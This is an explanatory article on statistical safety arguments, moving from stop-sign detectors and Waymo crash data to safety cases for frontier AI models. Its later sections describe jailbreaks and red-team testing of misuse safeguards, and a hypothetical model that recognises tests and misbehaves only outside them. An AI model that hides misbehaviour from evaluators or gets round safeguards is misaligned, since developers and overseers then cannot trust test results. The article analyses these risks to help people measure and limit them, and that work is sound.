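Waymo has looked for other evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover only crashes that humans had, so they can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only an automated car would cause.

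If Waymo's cars really cause deaths at a rate 80% below the national one, driving about 580 million miles would give the company a better than 90% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that they are safer. That is a little over twice the distance it has driven. By then, much of that distance would have been driven with software that Waymo no longer uses.

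## From a test result to a claim about operation

Waymo can count its crashes over hundreds of millions of miles, but developers who want to release a new detector have only a test set. The binomial bound they calculate from it applies to images drawn the same way as the test images. To claim a failure rate on the road, they also have to argue that images there will be similar, or estimate how much the differences could add to the rate.

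### How a correct bound can fail on the road

Herd and Burton write that the measured rate is approximately equal to the rate in operation. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for any other reason the two rates might differ.

Kläs, Jöckel, Adler and Reich are four of the German engineers who proposed arguing a numerical target alongside ALARP. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, they list three conditions that test data must meet. The developers must not have used the data to build the model, the inputs must represent the conditions of use, and the labels must be correct.

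A team can easily break the first condition without noticing. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a detector on the same test set and releases one that passes. If every version is exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 64% if the versions fail on different images.

Data can also become unrepresentative while people prepare it. Suppose labellers discard one image in 100 because it is too blurred to label, and the detector misses half of the stop signs in such images. The detector will still encounter these images on the road, where they add 0.5 percentage points to its miss rate. If the detector is allowed to miss only one sign in 500, this addition alone is two and a half times the limit.

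Wrong labels hide failures more directly. If a labeller misses a half-hidden stop sign and the detector misses it too, the test counts the detector's output as correct.

Even if the data met all three conditions on the day of the test, the operating environment can change later. Kläs and colleagues mention a car that crosses from Germany into France, a new design of stop sign, and streets that gradually fill with unfamiliar buildings and vehicles.

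### The stop-sign calculation

Kläs and colleagues try to quantify these problems. Their example is a component that decides whether an image contains a stop sign. A safety violation occurs when the component misses a sign and gives no warning that its answer may be wrong. The developers must show, with 99.99% confidence, that the probability of a violation is at most 0.002 for each image with a stop sign.

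The developers test the component on 100,000 images of stop signs from public streets in Germany. They don't need images without a sign, because only misses count. If the labels are perfect and nobody ever uses the component outside Germany, the ordinary binomial bound is enough, and the developers meet the target if the component misses fewer than 149 signs. That is a measured miss rate of less than 0.15%, about a quarter below the target rate to allow for chance.

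**Use outside the domain.** Let *p* be the upper limit on the miss rate from the test, and *o* the share of uses that fall outside the intended domain. There are infinitely many possible inputs outside the domain, and the developers can't test a representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume that the component fails on every one:

$$p(1-o)+o \leq 0.002$$

Kläs and colleagues set *o* at 0.0005, or one use in 2,000, which lowers the permitted *p* from 0.002 to 0.0015. The estimate of *o* would come from records of where existing cars have driven and how often traffic signs have changed, and from expert judgement. They say statistics alone can rarely supply this estimate and advise experts to be pessimistic. If *o* reached 0.002, the claim would fail even for a component that never missed a sign in Germany.

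Some systems include a monitor that estimates how uncertain each answer is while the car is driving. When the monitor flags an answer, the car can switch to a simpler algorithm, slow down or ask the driver to take over, so a flagged miss doesn't count as a violation. In the example, the monitor flags 85 of 200 misses, or 42.5%. The lower limit at 99.99% confidence is about 30%, so the developers may claim a detection rate of only 0.30, which raises the permitted *p* to 0.0021.

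Satellite positioning can detect some use outside the domain by showing when the car has left Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of all use outside the domain happens abroad and that positioning detects 99% of that half, which gives an overall detection rate of 0.495. This raises the permitted *p* again, to 0.0025.

More sophisticated detectors compare each new image with the test images and flag unfamiliar ones. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them but leave their benefit out of the calculation. Developers cannot measure how often such a detector catches unfamiliar images, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the domain.

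**Label errors.** Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss, and subtract 0.001 from the permitted rate. With no other adjustments, the component must then miss fewer than 64 signs instead of fewer than 149.

The table shows the effect of each step. Kläs and colleagues give the rates and the two counts in the top row. The other counts come from the same binomial bound.

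| Included so far | Permitted *p* | Misses allowed | Permitted *p* with label errors | Misses allowed with label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 148 | 0.0010 | 63 |
| Use outside the domain | 0.0015 | about 105 | 0.0005 | about 25 |
| Detection of misses | 0.0021 | about 160 | 0.0011 | about 75 |
| Detection of use outside the domain | 0.0025 | about 190 | 0.0015 | about 105 |

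In the second row, the component may miss only about 25 signs in 100,000 once label errors are included. It has to do eight times better in the test than the developers claim it will do on the road.

The worst-case assumption about labels accounts for much of this. If label errors were independent of misses, a component that misses one sign in 1,000 would have only about one hidden miss in a million images. Kläs and colleagues reject that assumption because images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the model too. The true number of hidden misses probably lies between the two estimates, which differ by a factor of 1,000. Paying people to check the labels may therefore be worthwhile. Halving the label errors in the top row would raise the number of permitted misses from 63 to about 105.

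Kläs and colleagues also name correlated images and biased data collection as threats, but they calculate an adjustment only for labels. Correlation could be a bigger problem than labels. If every image of a sign gives the same result, the developers need at least 4,601 different signs, so a perfect score on 100,000 images of only 4,000 signs wouldn't be enough.

### Checking the algebra

When the monitor catches a share *d* of the misses, an undetected miss inside the domain requires three things: the car is inside the domain, the component misses the sign, and the monitor misses the error. The exact condition is:

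$$p(1-o)(1-d)+o \leq 0.002$$

Kläs and colleagues use 1 − *o* − *d* instead of (1 − *o*)(1 − *d*), which slightly overstates the monitor's effect. In the example, the permitted *p* changes by only about one part in 5,000, so the published figures still hold. The shortcut would matter if both shares were large. With *o* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.5, for instance, the exact factor is 0.4, but the shortcut gives 0.3. If positioning catches a share *e* of the use outside the domain, the last term becomes *o*(1 − *e*).

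An earlier line of their algebra simplifies *p*(1 − *o*) + *o* to 1 − *p*(1 − *o*). This is correct only if *p* in the result is the success rate. If *p* is the failure rate, the correct form is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). The worked numbers don't depend on this line.

A larger inconsistency concerns the monitor, whose detection rate of 0.30 comes from a sample of 200 misses. Kläs and colleagues get this number by multiplying 100,000 images by 0.002. But a component that missed 200 signs in the test would have an upper limit of about 0.0026 and would fail at every step. A component that only just passed at this step would supply about 160 misses for testing the monitor. If the monitor caught the same share of these, its lower limit would be about 0.29, so the result barely changes. But better components supply fewer misses, which makes their monitors harder to assess. If a component missed only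 ten signs, even a monitor that caught all ten would have a lower limit of 0.4 at this confidence level.

To adjust for label errors, Kläs and colleagues subtract them from the permitted *p*, which assumes that the monitor catches 30% of the unseen misses as well. It might catch none of them, particularly if they involve unusual images. In that case, the permitted rate in the third row falls from 0.0011 to about 0.0007.

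The confidence level needs a correction too. Each bound at 99.99% confidence has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so two are guaranteed to hold together with only 99.98% confidence, and five with only 99.95%. The developers can restore 99.99% confidence overall by calculating each of five bounds at 99.998%, which lowers the number of misses allowed in the basic case only from 148 to about 144. This correction works for bounds calculated from data, but not for an expert's estimate of *o*, which isn't based on a sampling procedure. An error in that estimate can matter far more. If the true value of *o* is 0.0015 instead of 0.0005, the permitted *p* in the second row falls from 0.0015 to 0.0005.

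The calculation doesn't include false alarms. A monitor that flagged every answer as doubtful would have a perfect detection rate, so any component, however bad, would meet the target. The developers therefore need a separate limit on false alarms, because a car that keeps slowing down for no reason creates other risks.

### Discounting a result for doubt

Kläs and colleagues need a rate for each problem, but developers may have a doubt that they can't express as a rate, such as whether their list of weather conditions is complete. Herd and Burton handle such doubts with subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures, these are:

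$$\text{belief}=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\quad \text{disbelief}=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\quad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Before any tests, the opinion is entirely uncertainty, and the uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate. Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution over the true success rate. If the developers only partly trust a result, they multiply its belief and disbelief by their degree of trust and add the amount removed to the uncertainty.

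Herd and Burton tried this on a network that recognises German traffic signs. It found 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. They took 95.6% as a cautious estimate to allow for the small sample, and lowered it to 94% after considering how well the network's stated probabilities matched its results. They then varied how much of the specified range of conditions the data covered. With 99% coverage the lower estimate was 91%, and with 90% coverage it was 70%. (The interval behind the 95.6% appears in the paper as a 95% interval but matches a 99% one. At 95%, the same counts give a lower end of about 96.2%.)

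Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) apply subjective logic to numerical safety requirements because it is often unclear how test metrics relate to them. Suppose, for example, that a detector has to succeed in 98% of cases and passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. On the test results alone, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 99.4%, above the requirement. Now suppose the developers set their trust in the labels at 99% and in the representativeness of the data at 99.5%, which gives a combined trust of 98.5%. The expected success rate falls to 98.76%, and the lower end of the interval falls to about 96.3%, below the requirement.

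More testing would hardly help. After the discount, the 40,000 tests count for about as much as 131 fully trusted ones, and four million tests with the same success rate would count for about as much as 132. To get a better result, the developers would have to check the labels or collect more representative data.

The figure of 98.76% also depends on the default probability of success that subjective logic needs for cases without evidence. Herd and Burton use 50%. With a default of 90%, the same tests and the same doubts would give an expected success rate of 99.36%.

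It's also unclear whether 99% trust in the labels means that 1% of them are wrong or that there is a 1% chance that the whole data set is useless. If the developers mean that 1% of labels are wrong and 0.5% of uses are outside the domain, they can use the worst-case method of Kläs and colleagues, which gives a lower limit of about 97.9%. This also fails the requirement, but narrowly. A reviewer can check both inputs by relabelling a sample of images and looking at where the cars have driven. Herd and Burton acknowledge that their results measure "subjective trust" and that researchers still need to test how well the results capture real statistical uncertainty.

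### Weighting errors by expected use

Another way to get from a test to the road is to estimate the error rate separately for each kind of input, then weight the results by how often each kind occurs. Dong, Huang and colleagues do this in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and calculate:

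$$\lambda=\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here *λ* is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input, Op*ᵢ* is the probability that this input falls in cell *i*, and *λᵢ* is the model's error rate within that cell. The main advantage is that when usage changes, developers can update the cell probabilities Op*ᵢ* and keep the error rates *λᵢ*.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. In real image collections, images with different labels usually differ by some minimum amount, so such a size should exist.
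2. Estimate how often operation produces inputs in each cell by smoothing the distribution of the collected data.
3. Generate random inputs within each cell and count how often the model gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each error rate by its weight, add up the products, and combine the statistical uncertainties into an upper limit.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, where each input is two numbers. Using 250 × 250 cells, they estimate the model's error rate at 0.49%, compared with 1.8% on ordinary test data. On two other sets of points, the estimates were 0.83% and 0.52%, compared with test error rates of 8% and 0.79%.

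A likely cause is how the method labels empty cells, which contain no collected data. Nobody knows the correct answer there, so the method takes a vote among the model's own predictions. This works if the model is usually right within the cell. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout, the method records an error rate of zero. The method is therefore good at finding inconsistent answers but can miss the systematic errors that worry safety engineers.

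The published upper limit for the first data set is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. The table lists a variance of 0.000004, and the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give an upper limit of about 0.88%. The published limit is right only if the listed figure is the standard deviation.

Images are harder to divide into cells. With ten numbers per input instead of two, the same division would produce about 10²⁴ cells, and an image contains far more than ten numbers. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a short list of features, estimate the weights from these, and test only a sample of cells. They have to assume that the choice of sample is the main source of uncertainty, so the upper limit does not account for errors in the weights or in the cells' error rates.

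They also assume that the collected data reflect real use, but point out that developers often balance training data so that each category is well represented. Weights calculated from balanced data would reflect how the data were collected rather than how often each category occurs on the road.

### Can anyone measure confidence in an argument?

A bound on a miss rate describes something that developers could in principle count. Some researchers also calculate a number for confidence in the whole assurance argument, including claims such as "the list of hazards is complete". Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed these techniques in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*. They found that proponents usually supported a technique with an example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway constructed other cases in which the techniques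 gave implausible answers, and concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to release a critical system.

*A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) gives the example of a detector that finds 500 of 510 construction signs, provided that the camera works properly and the weather is within the specified range. Herd, Zacchi and Burton judge these assumptions "very likely true with high confidence", which they convert into a belief of 0.874, a disbelief of 0.051 and an uncertainty of 0.075. This implies about a 9% chance that the assumptions are false, in which case they assume that nothing is known about what the system does.

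The result is an expected success rate of 98%, the same as in the test, with a lower limit of 89.6%. The published figures imply that the calculation counts about 98% of the uncommitted weight as success. If the system succeeded half the time when its assumptions fail, the expected rate would be about 94%, and if it always failed in those cases, the rate would be about 89%. The expected value alone does not show that the argument does not cover a broken camera.

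The inputs are also a problem, because two experts may convert a phrase such as "very likely" into different numbers, and the phrase doesn't justify a figure with three decimal places. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* notes that numerical confidence methods depend on reliable values for each part of an argument, so the methods are also subject to judgement. Other scores aren't probabilities. One technique counts how many of the listed doubts developers have resolved, but Herd and Burton warn that resolving three out of five doesn't justify 60% confidence. The score also ignores doubts that nobody listed.

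Herd and colleagues cite Graydon and Holloway's criticism and accept that no formalism can guarantee that the confidence it produces is right. They reply that developers should look for doubts about the evidence and include them in the argument. They also separate two claims that are easy to confuse: that the system works when its assumptions hold, and that it stays safe when they don't. In their example, the second claim has no supporting evidence, so the developers can see what to work on next even if they ignore the final number.

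Another reply is to define the numbers more carefully. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) treats two opinions as independent only if their evidence doesn't overlap. By this definition, Herd and Burton's figures for the traffic-sign network aren't independent, because they measured both its recall and the quality of its stated probabilities on the same 480 images. A clear definition helps reviewers find double counting, but it can't show that an expert's 99% is well founded. To show that, researchers would have to compare many past scores with what later happened to the systems.

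The criticism is much weaker against the calculation by Kläs and colleagues, because they don't score the argument and each of their inputs is a frequency that somebody could check. The best use of confidence scores is probably to compare versions of one argument and see which doubt lowers the result most. A release decision should rest on the measured rates and the written reasons for trusting them.

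### Monitoring after release

Once the cars are on the road, developers can check some of these frequencies directly. Positioning data show how often cars leave the intended area, and camera images show how much of the driving is in rain or at night. Suppose a detector misses 0.05% of signs in dry weather, 0.4% in daytime rain and 3% in rain at night. If these conditions account for 90%, 8% and 2% of signs, the detector misses about 0.14% overall, within a limit of 0.2%. If the share in rain at night rises to 6% and the dry-weather share falls to 86%, the detector misses about 0.26% and exceeds the limit. *CUBICS* (2026) also estimates performance by situation.

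Misses are harder to monitor, because the car has no record of a sign it didn't detect. Sometimes it detects the sign a moment later, and its software can then infer the earlier miss. Developers can also compare the detector's output with a map or with what other cars detected at the same place. All these checks overlook some misses, and an outdated map also produces false reports of misses.

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass ten stop signs a day meets 100,000 signs in ten days, as many as the test set contains. At the limit of 0.002, the fleet would miss 20 signs a day. If the developers notice only a quarter of the misses, they will see five a day and may conclude that the detector is four times better than it is. To avoid this, they can have people label a random sample of recorded approaches, chosen regardless of what the detector reported. A sample of 4,601 independent approaches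 without a miss would support the original claim again at 99.99% confidence.

Developers also have to decide how to combine field data with the original test. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts with a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. Suppose it then meets 1,000 cones on the road and misses 70, a recall of 93%. A detector as good as the test suggested would almost never miss so many by chance, but adding the counts gives a recall of 94.9%, which makes the decline look small. Pooling the data assumes that nothing has changed, which is what the monitoring is supposed to check. Developers should first compare the two sets of results, and combine them only if they agree.

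Frequent checks will also produce false alarms. If the developers run a weekly check that has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, they have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. They can set a stricter threshold or use a sequential test, but they need to choose the method before they see the data. Otherwise they will be tempted to dismiss an inconvenient alarm as bad luck.

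### When a claim should lapse

For some claims, developers can calculate before release when they will stop holding. Kläs and colleagues treat *o*, the share of use outside the domain, as a quantity that grows over time. Suppose a component's test gives an upper limit of 0.0012 on its miss rate, and the developers don't count any risk reduction from monitors. The component meets the target of 0.002 as long as *o* stays below about 0.0008. If *o* starts at 0.0002 and grows by 0.0002 a year, the claim stops holding after three years, even if nobody has reported a failure.

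Other claims should lapse when a particular event occurs, such as when the developers install new software or move the camera, the weather differs from what they expected, or an audit finds twice as many label errors as they assumed. The safety case should state each of these conditions next to the evidence that depends on it, with a threshold where possible, so that nobody has to decide under pressure whether a change is serious enough for the claim to lapse.

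A single missed sign is usually not such an event, because a limit of one in 500 allows for misses, but its cause may be. If a car misses a sign because a town has introduced a new design, every car with that software will probably miss every sign of that design. The developers then need to find out how many such signs there are and add them to *o*, without waiting for misses to exceed the limit.

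The cars can sometimes keep driving after a claim lapses. If rain at night has risen to 6% of driving, the developers could exclude it from the domain, which lowers the overall miss rate from 0.26% to about 0.08%. This works only if the cars can recognise rain at night and reliably avoid driving in it. If they fail one time in 100, and the developers assume that the detector misses every sign on those occasions, the overall miss rate rises to about 0.14%, which is still within the limit.

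## Statistical safety claims for general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, has no single task, whereas the developers of a stop-sign detector know what it has to find. People use the same model to write software, summarise contracts and ask about their symptoms, and a few use it to plan fraud or look for ways to make a weapon. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, have begun to adopt safety cases from other industries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, says a safety case for misuse should show that the risk is "tolerably low". Developers have to decide what to count before they can put a number on that risk.

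### What the percentage would measure

Suppose an assistant receives a billion requests a day. One request in 100,000 asks for help with something seriously harmful, and the assistant gives useful help with one in ten of those. People who attempt a crime this way make 100 such requests each, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and each success costs the victims $1 million. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how many different failure rates one assistant can have:

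| What the developers count | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers per request | one in a million |
| Harmful answers per harmful request | one in ten |
| Successful crimes per attempt | one in 10,000 |
| Expected harm per year | about $3.7 million |

The first figure sounds the most reassuring and is the least useful. If total traffic doubled because more people used the assistant for harmless work, the figure would fall to one in two million, even though the assistant would help just as many criminals. The second figure doesn't depend on harmless traffic, so it measures the safeguards better. But it doesn't show whether the answers did any damage, and a criminal might have found the same information in a library. The third figure comes closer to measuring harm, though it includes crimes that would have succeeded without the assistant. The fourth describes what the public cares about, but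 developers can calculate it only if they know all the other quantities.

Expected harm also does not show how bad the worst outcome could be. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $3.7 billion disaster has about the same expected harm as three or four $1 million frauds every year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that regulators in other industries more often set several limits for deaths, each pairing a severity with a likelihood.

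### One in a million, a billion times a day

A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million will fail 1,000 times a day. At the same failure rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each pass ten stop signs a day would miss one sign a day.

To average one failure a year, the assistant could fail only once in 365 billion requests. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take about 1.1 trillion independent requests without a failure. That is three years of the assistant's entire traffic, and its developers would probably have replaced the model by then.

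Whether 1,000 harmful answers a day is tolerable depends on what kind they are. If one in a million led to a death, there would be about one death every three years, but if one in 1,000 did, there would be one a day. Developers therefore need separate limits for different kinds of harmful answer, as they do for different kinds of error by a car.

### What the driving case supplies

Developers can restrict a car to daytime driving in one city, but an equivalent restriction is hard to define for a general-purpose model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train such a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what it can do. Assuming in the safety contract that users mean no harm would exclude the cases that worry developers most.

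A company that builds a product on the model can define a narrower domain. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to a government system for evaluating tenders, which has a definite task. But they warn that the supplier may change the underlying model without notice, and the earlier test results would then be for a different system.

The mix of requests also changes over time, as driving conditions do, but some users of a general-purpose model deliberately look for its failures. Someone who wants forbidden help can keep rewording the request. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers can learn very little about this attacker from a failure rate measured on ordinary requests.

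Attackers can also share what they find. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for almost any request. Suppose 300 skilled testers each spend 100 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and none finds one. With 95% confidence, at most about 1% of similar attackers would find one in the same time. If 10,000 such attackers try, that bound allows about 100 of them to succeed. If just one publishes the jailbreak, everyone else can use it immediately. Failures are then no longer independent, and the model's failure rate can rise suddenly without any change to the model.

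Harm from driving has also been recorded for a long time, which let Waymo compare its crashes with those of human drivers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that historical data are sparse or absent for rare, severe harms from frontier models, and that no relevant data exist for loss of control over an AI system. Public databases collect AI incidents, but reporting is voluntary. Where data are lacking, developers may have to ask experts for estimates.

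Finally, a general-purpose model, unlike a detector, can detect signs that an input is a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real case in 100 but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. It will misbehave in only one test in 10,000. Developers who run 3,000 tests have a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and would then claim a rate of at most one in 1,000, which is ten times too low. With three million tests, they would measure a rate of about one in 10,000 quite precisely, but that is 100 times too low.

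Tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. A model that fails a hacking test may pass it six months later if someone has built better software around it.

Developers can gather statistical evidence despite these differences. For example, they can measure how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests, or how long a group of testers takes to get past its safeguards. But it is difficult to use such measurements to support claims about harm in the world.

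### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler and colleagues distinguish between two ways of deciding that a model is too dangerous to release as it stands. One is a risk threshold, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might set a maximum number of percentage points by which a model may raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. US aviation has limits of this kind, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may happen at most once in a billion flight hours.

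A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test what a model can do, but not how many people would misuse it or how well society would cope. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mainly reflect whether harm is possible and often neglect how likely it is.

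(Regulators also use the amount of computation that went into training a model, which is easier to measure but a weaker guide to risk. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.)

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a company will accept an additional one-in-10,000 chance per year of a successful attack, and experts think 20 people a year would attempt one. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most one in 200,000. Nobody can measure such a small change directly, so the company asks experts which abilities would cause it and tests the model for those. If 200 people would attempt an attack, the permitted increase is ten times smaller and the capability threshold may need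 to be lower, but a company that sets only a capability threshold never has to consider how many people would try.

### Marginal risk

Companies also have to choose what to compare a model with. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a baseline situation. Positive risk balance is a similar comparison that uses human drivers as the baseline. For frontier models, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model as the baseline.

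Looking at marginal risk makes sense. If a dangerous recipe is already easy to find, a model that refuses to give it protects hardly anyone, and attributing every attack that uses the recipe to the model would exaggerate the model's effect.

However, the baseline can move. If each new model is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the one before, the risk could grow 2.6-fold after ten releases, even if every release met its limit. Comparing each model with a baseline from before the first release would reveal the increase.

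Comparing a model with competitors' models can also hide risk that they create together. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1% without AI and 3% if either of two companies releases an unprotected model, and that a second model adds no further risk. If both do, each company can truthfully say that its model makes no difference because the other is already available, even though together they have tripled the risk. To measure that increase, each would need to calculate the risk if both withdrew their models, which neither can arrange alone.

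### What developers' frameworks contain

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks describing how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure how closely each document matches a deliberately demanding ideal and don't estimate how safe the models are, since a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

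None of the twelve companies specifies both a severity of harm and the probability of that harm it would accept. Some do quantify severity. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither company says whether it would accept a one-in-100 chance of such an event or only a one-in-a-million chance.

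A few capability thresholds are also numerical. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for speeding up AI research if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. Most companies instead use phrases like "meaningful uplift" (uplift is an increase in someone's ability to cause harm) without defining "meaningful".

No framework sets a measurable limit for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues give "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of what they were looking for. Such a limit would be an improvement, but less complete than the claim about the stop-sign detector. The company would also have to specify whether the 1% is a share of requests, attempts or attackers, how skilled the attackers are, how long they have, and the confidence level.

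Stelling and colleagues also found marginal-risk clauses in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's allowed it to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. This is the reasoning of the two companies in the example above. (Anthropic replaced that version of its framework in February 2026.)

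The law doesn't necessarily require numerical risk estimates either. Ziosi and colleagues describe the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers must apply risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin for uncertainty. Developers may express a risk estimate as ranges of probability and of damage in euros, or with a word such as "moderate".

### A worked example for misuse safeguards

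*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could argue that an AI assistant meets a numerical limit on harm. Without safeguards, the hypothetical assistant would help beginners cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the safeguarded assistant adds less expected harm than a chosen limit, which the paper does not specify.

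The safeguards include training the assistant to refuse harmful requests, automatic filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks and account bans. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and it updates the safeguards every 24 hours to block new ones.

To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. A red team, a group the developer pays to break the safeguards, then tries to get answers. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). The main result is a curve showing the hours of work needed to get a given number of answers. The developer doesn't ban anyone during this test, but adds the time that a separate team needed to get around a ban.

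The next step is to work out whether those hours would deter an attacker. Following Clymer and colleagues' definitions, the added harm per year is:

$$U=aD\left(\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt-\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt\right)$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt. The chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds is *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*) with the safeguarded assistant and *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) with no assistant.

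Nobody can observe *p*<sub>post</sub> directly, so the developer derives it from *p*<sub>pre</sub>, the chance of success with an unprotected assistant:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. The safeguards add *E*(*r*) days, a figure derived from the red team's results. The attacker makes the same progress as they would without safeguards but takes longer, and may give up before finishing.

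Suppose an unprotected attacker makes two requests a day, and the safeguards add one day per request. Sixty requests then take 90 days instead of 30. In a year 100 people make an attempt, of whom 90 give up after 90 days and ten continue for 360. With these and other invented figures, the chances of success are:

| Length of attempt | Attempts per year | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Safeguarded assistant |
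|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 360 days | 10 | 0.5% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.095 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.075 successes a year. If each success causes $100 million in damage, the added harm is $7.5 million a year, which is within a limit of, say, $10 million.

This result depends heavily on two inputs. If the safeguards add only half a day per request, 90 days of work with them achieve as much as 45 days without them, instead of 30. If that raises the chances of success to 0.2% and 1.5%, the added harm is $23.5 million. If the red team's result is right but 200 people make an attempt instead of 100, the added harm is $15 million. The developer can improve its estimate of the delay with more testing, but it relies on an expert to estimate the number of attempts at a rare and secret crime.

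The model is more reliable for estimating the share of added risk that the safeguards remove. An unprotected assistant would add 0.755 successes a year, so the safeguards remove about 90% of the added risk. That percentage doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the damage per success, because both cancel out, but it does depend on how long attackers persist and how much the assistant helps them.

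Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that they use a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can choose each one to overstate the risk. For instance, the red team should be more skilled than the beginners it represents, and its members may start with the requests that are easiest to get answered.

### When a safeguard suddenly fails

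The red team might miss a universal jailbreak that somebody else finds after release. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate a worst case in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. The risk rises gradually, because attackers still need weeks or months to complete an attempt. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit. Their hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month of seeing the risk approach the limit.

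The one-month period begins only when the developer identifies the problem. If a small group kept a jailbreak secret for three months, the safety margin would already be gone. The argument also doesn't work for harm that an attacker can cause in a few days or with a few requests. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

The developer also has to argue that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues offer two reasons to think it does. If a model had aims of its own, they probably wouldn't include helping a beginner cause a disaster, and language models didn't appear able to deceive testers reliably enough to pass safety tests. The second reason was a judgement about the models of early 2025, so a developer would have to justify it again for each new model.

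Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise frontier safety cases more generally for concentrating on tests before release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't fail in testing. For an AI model, such decisions could include changing the training so that the model learns less about making weapons. Evidence of these decisions is hard to express as a percentage, but it would give a reviewer a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on the red team having found every jailbreak.

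### How sure the developer is

A claim such as "the chance of a cyberattack that costs over $1 billion is at most 1%" does not specify how confident the developer is that it is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this confidence to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20.

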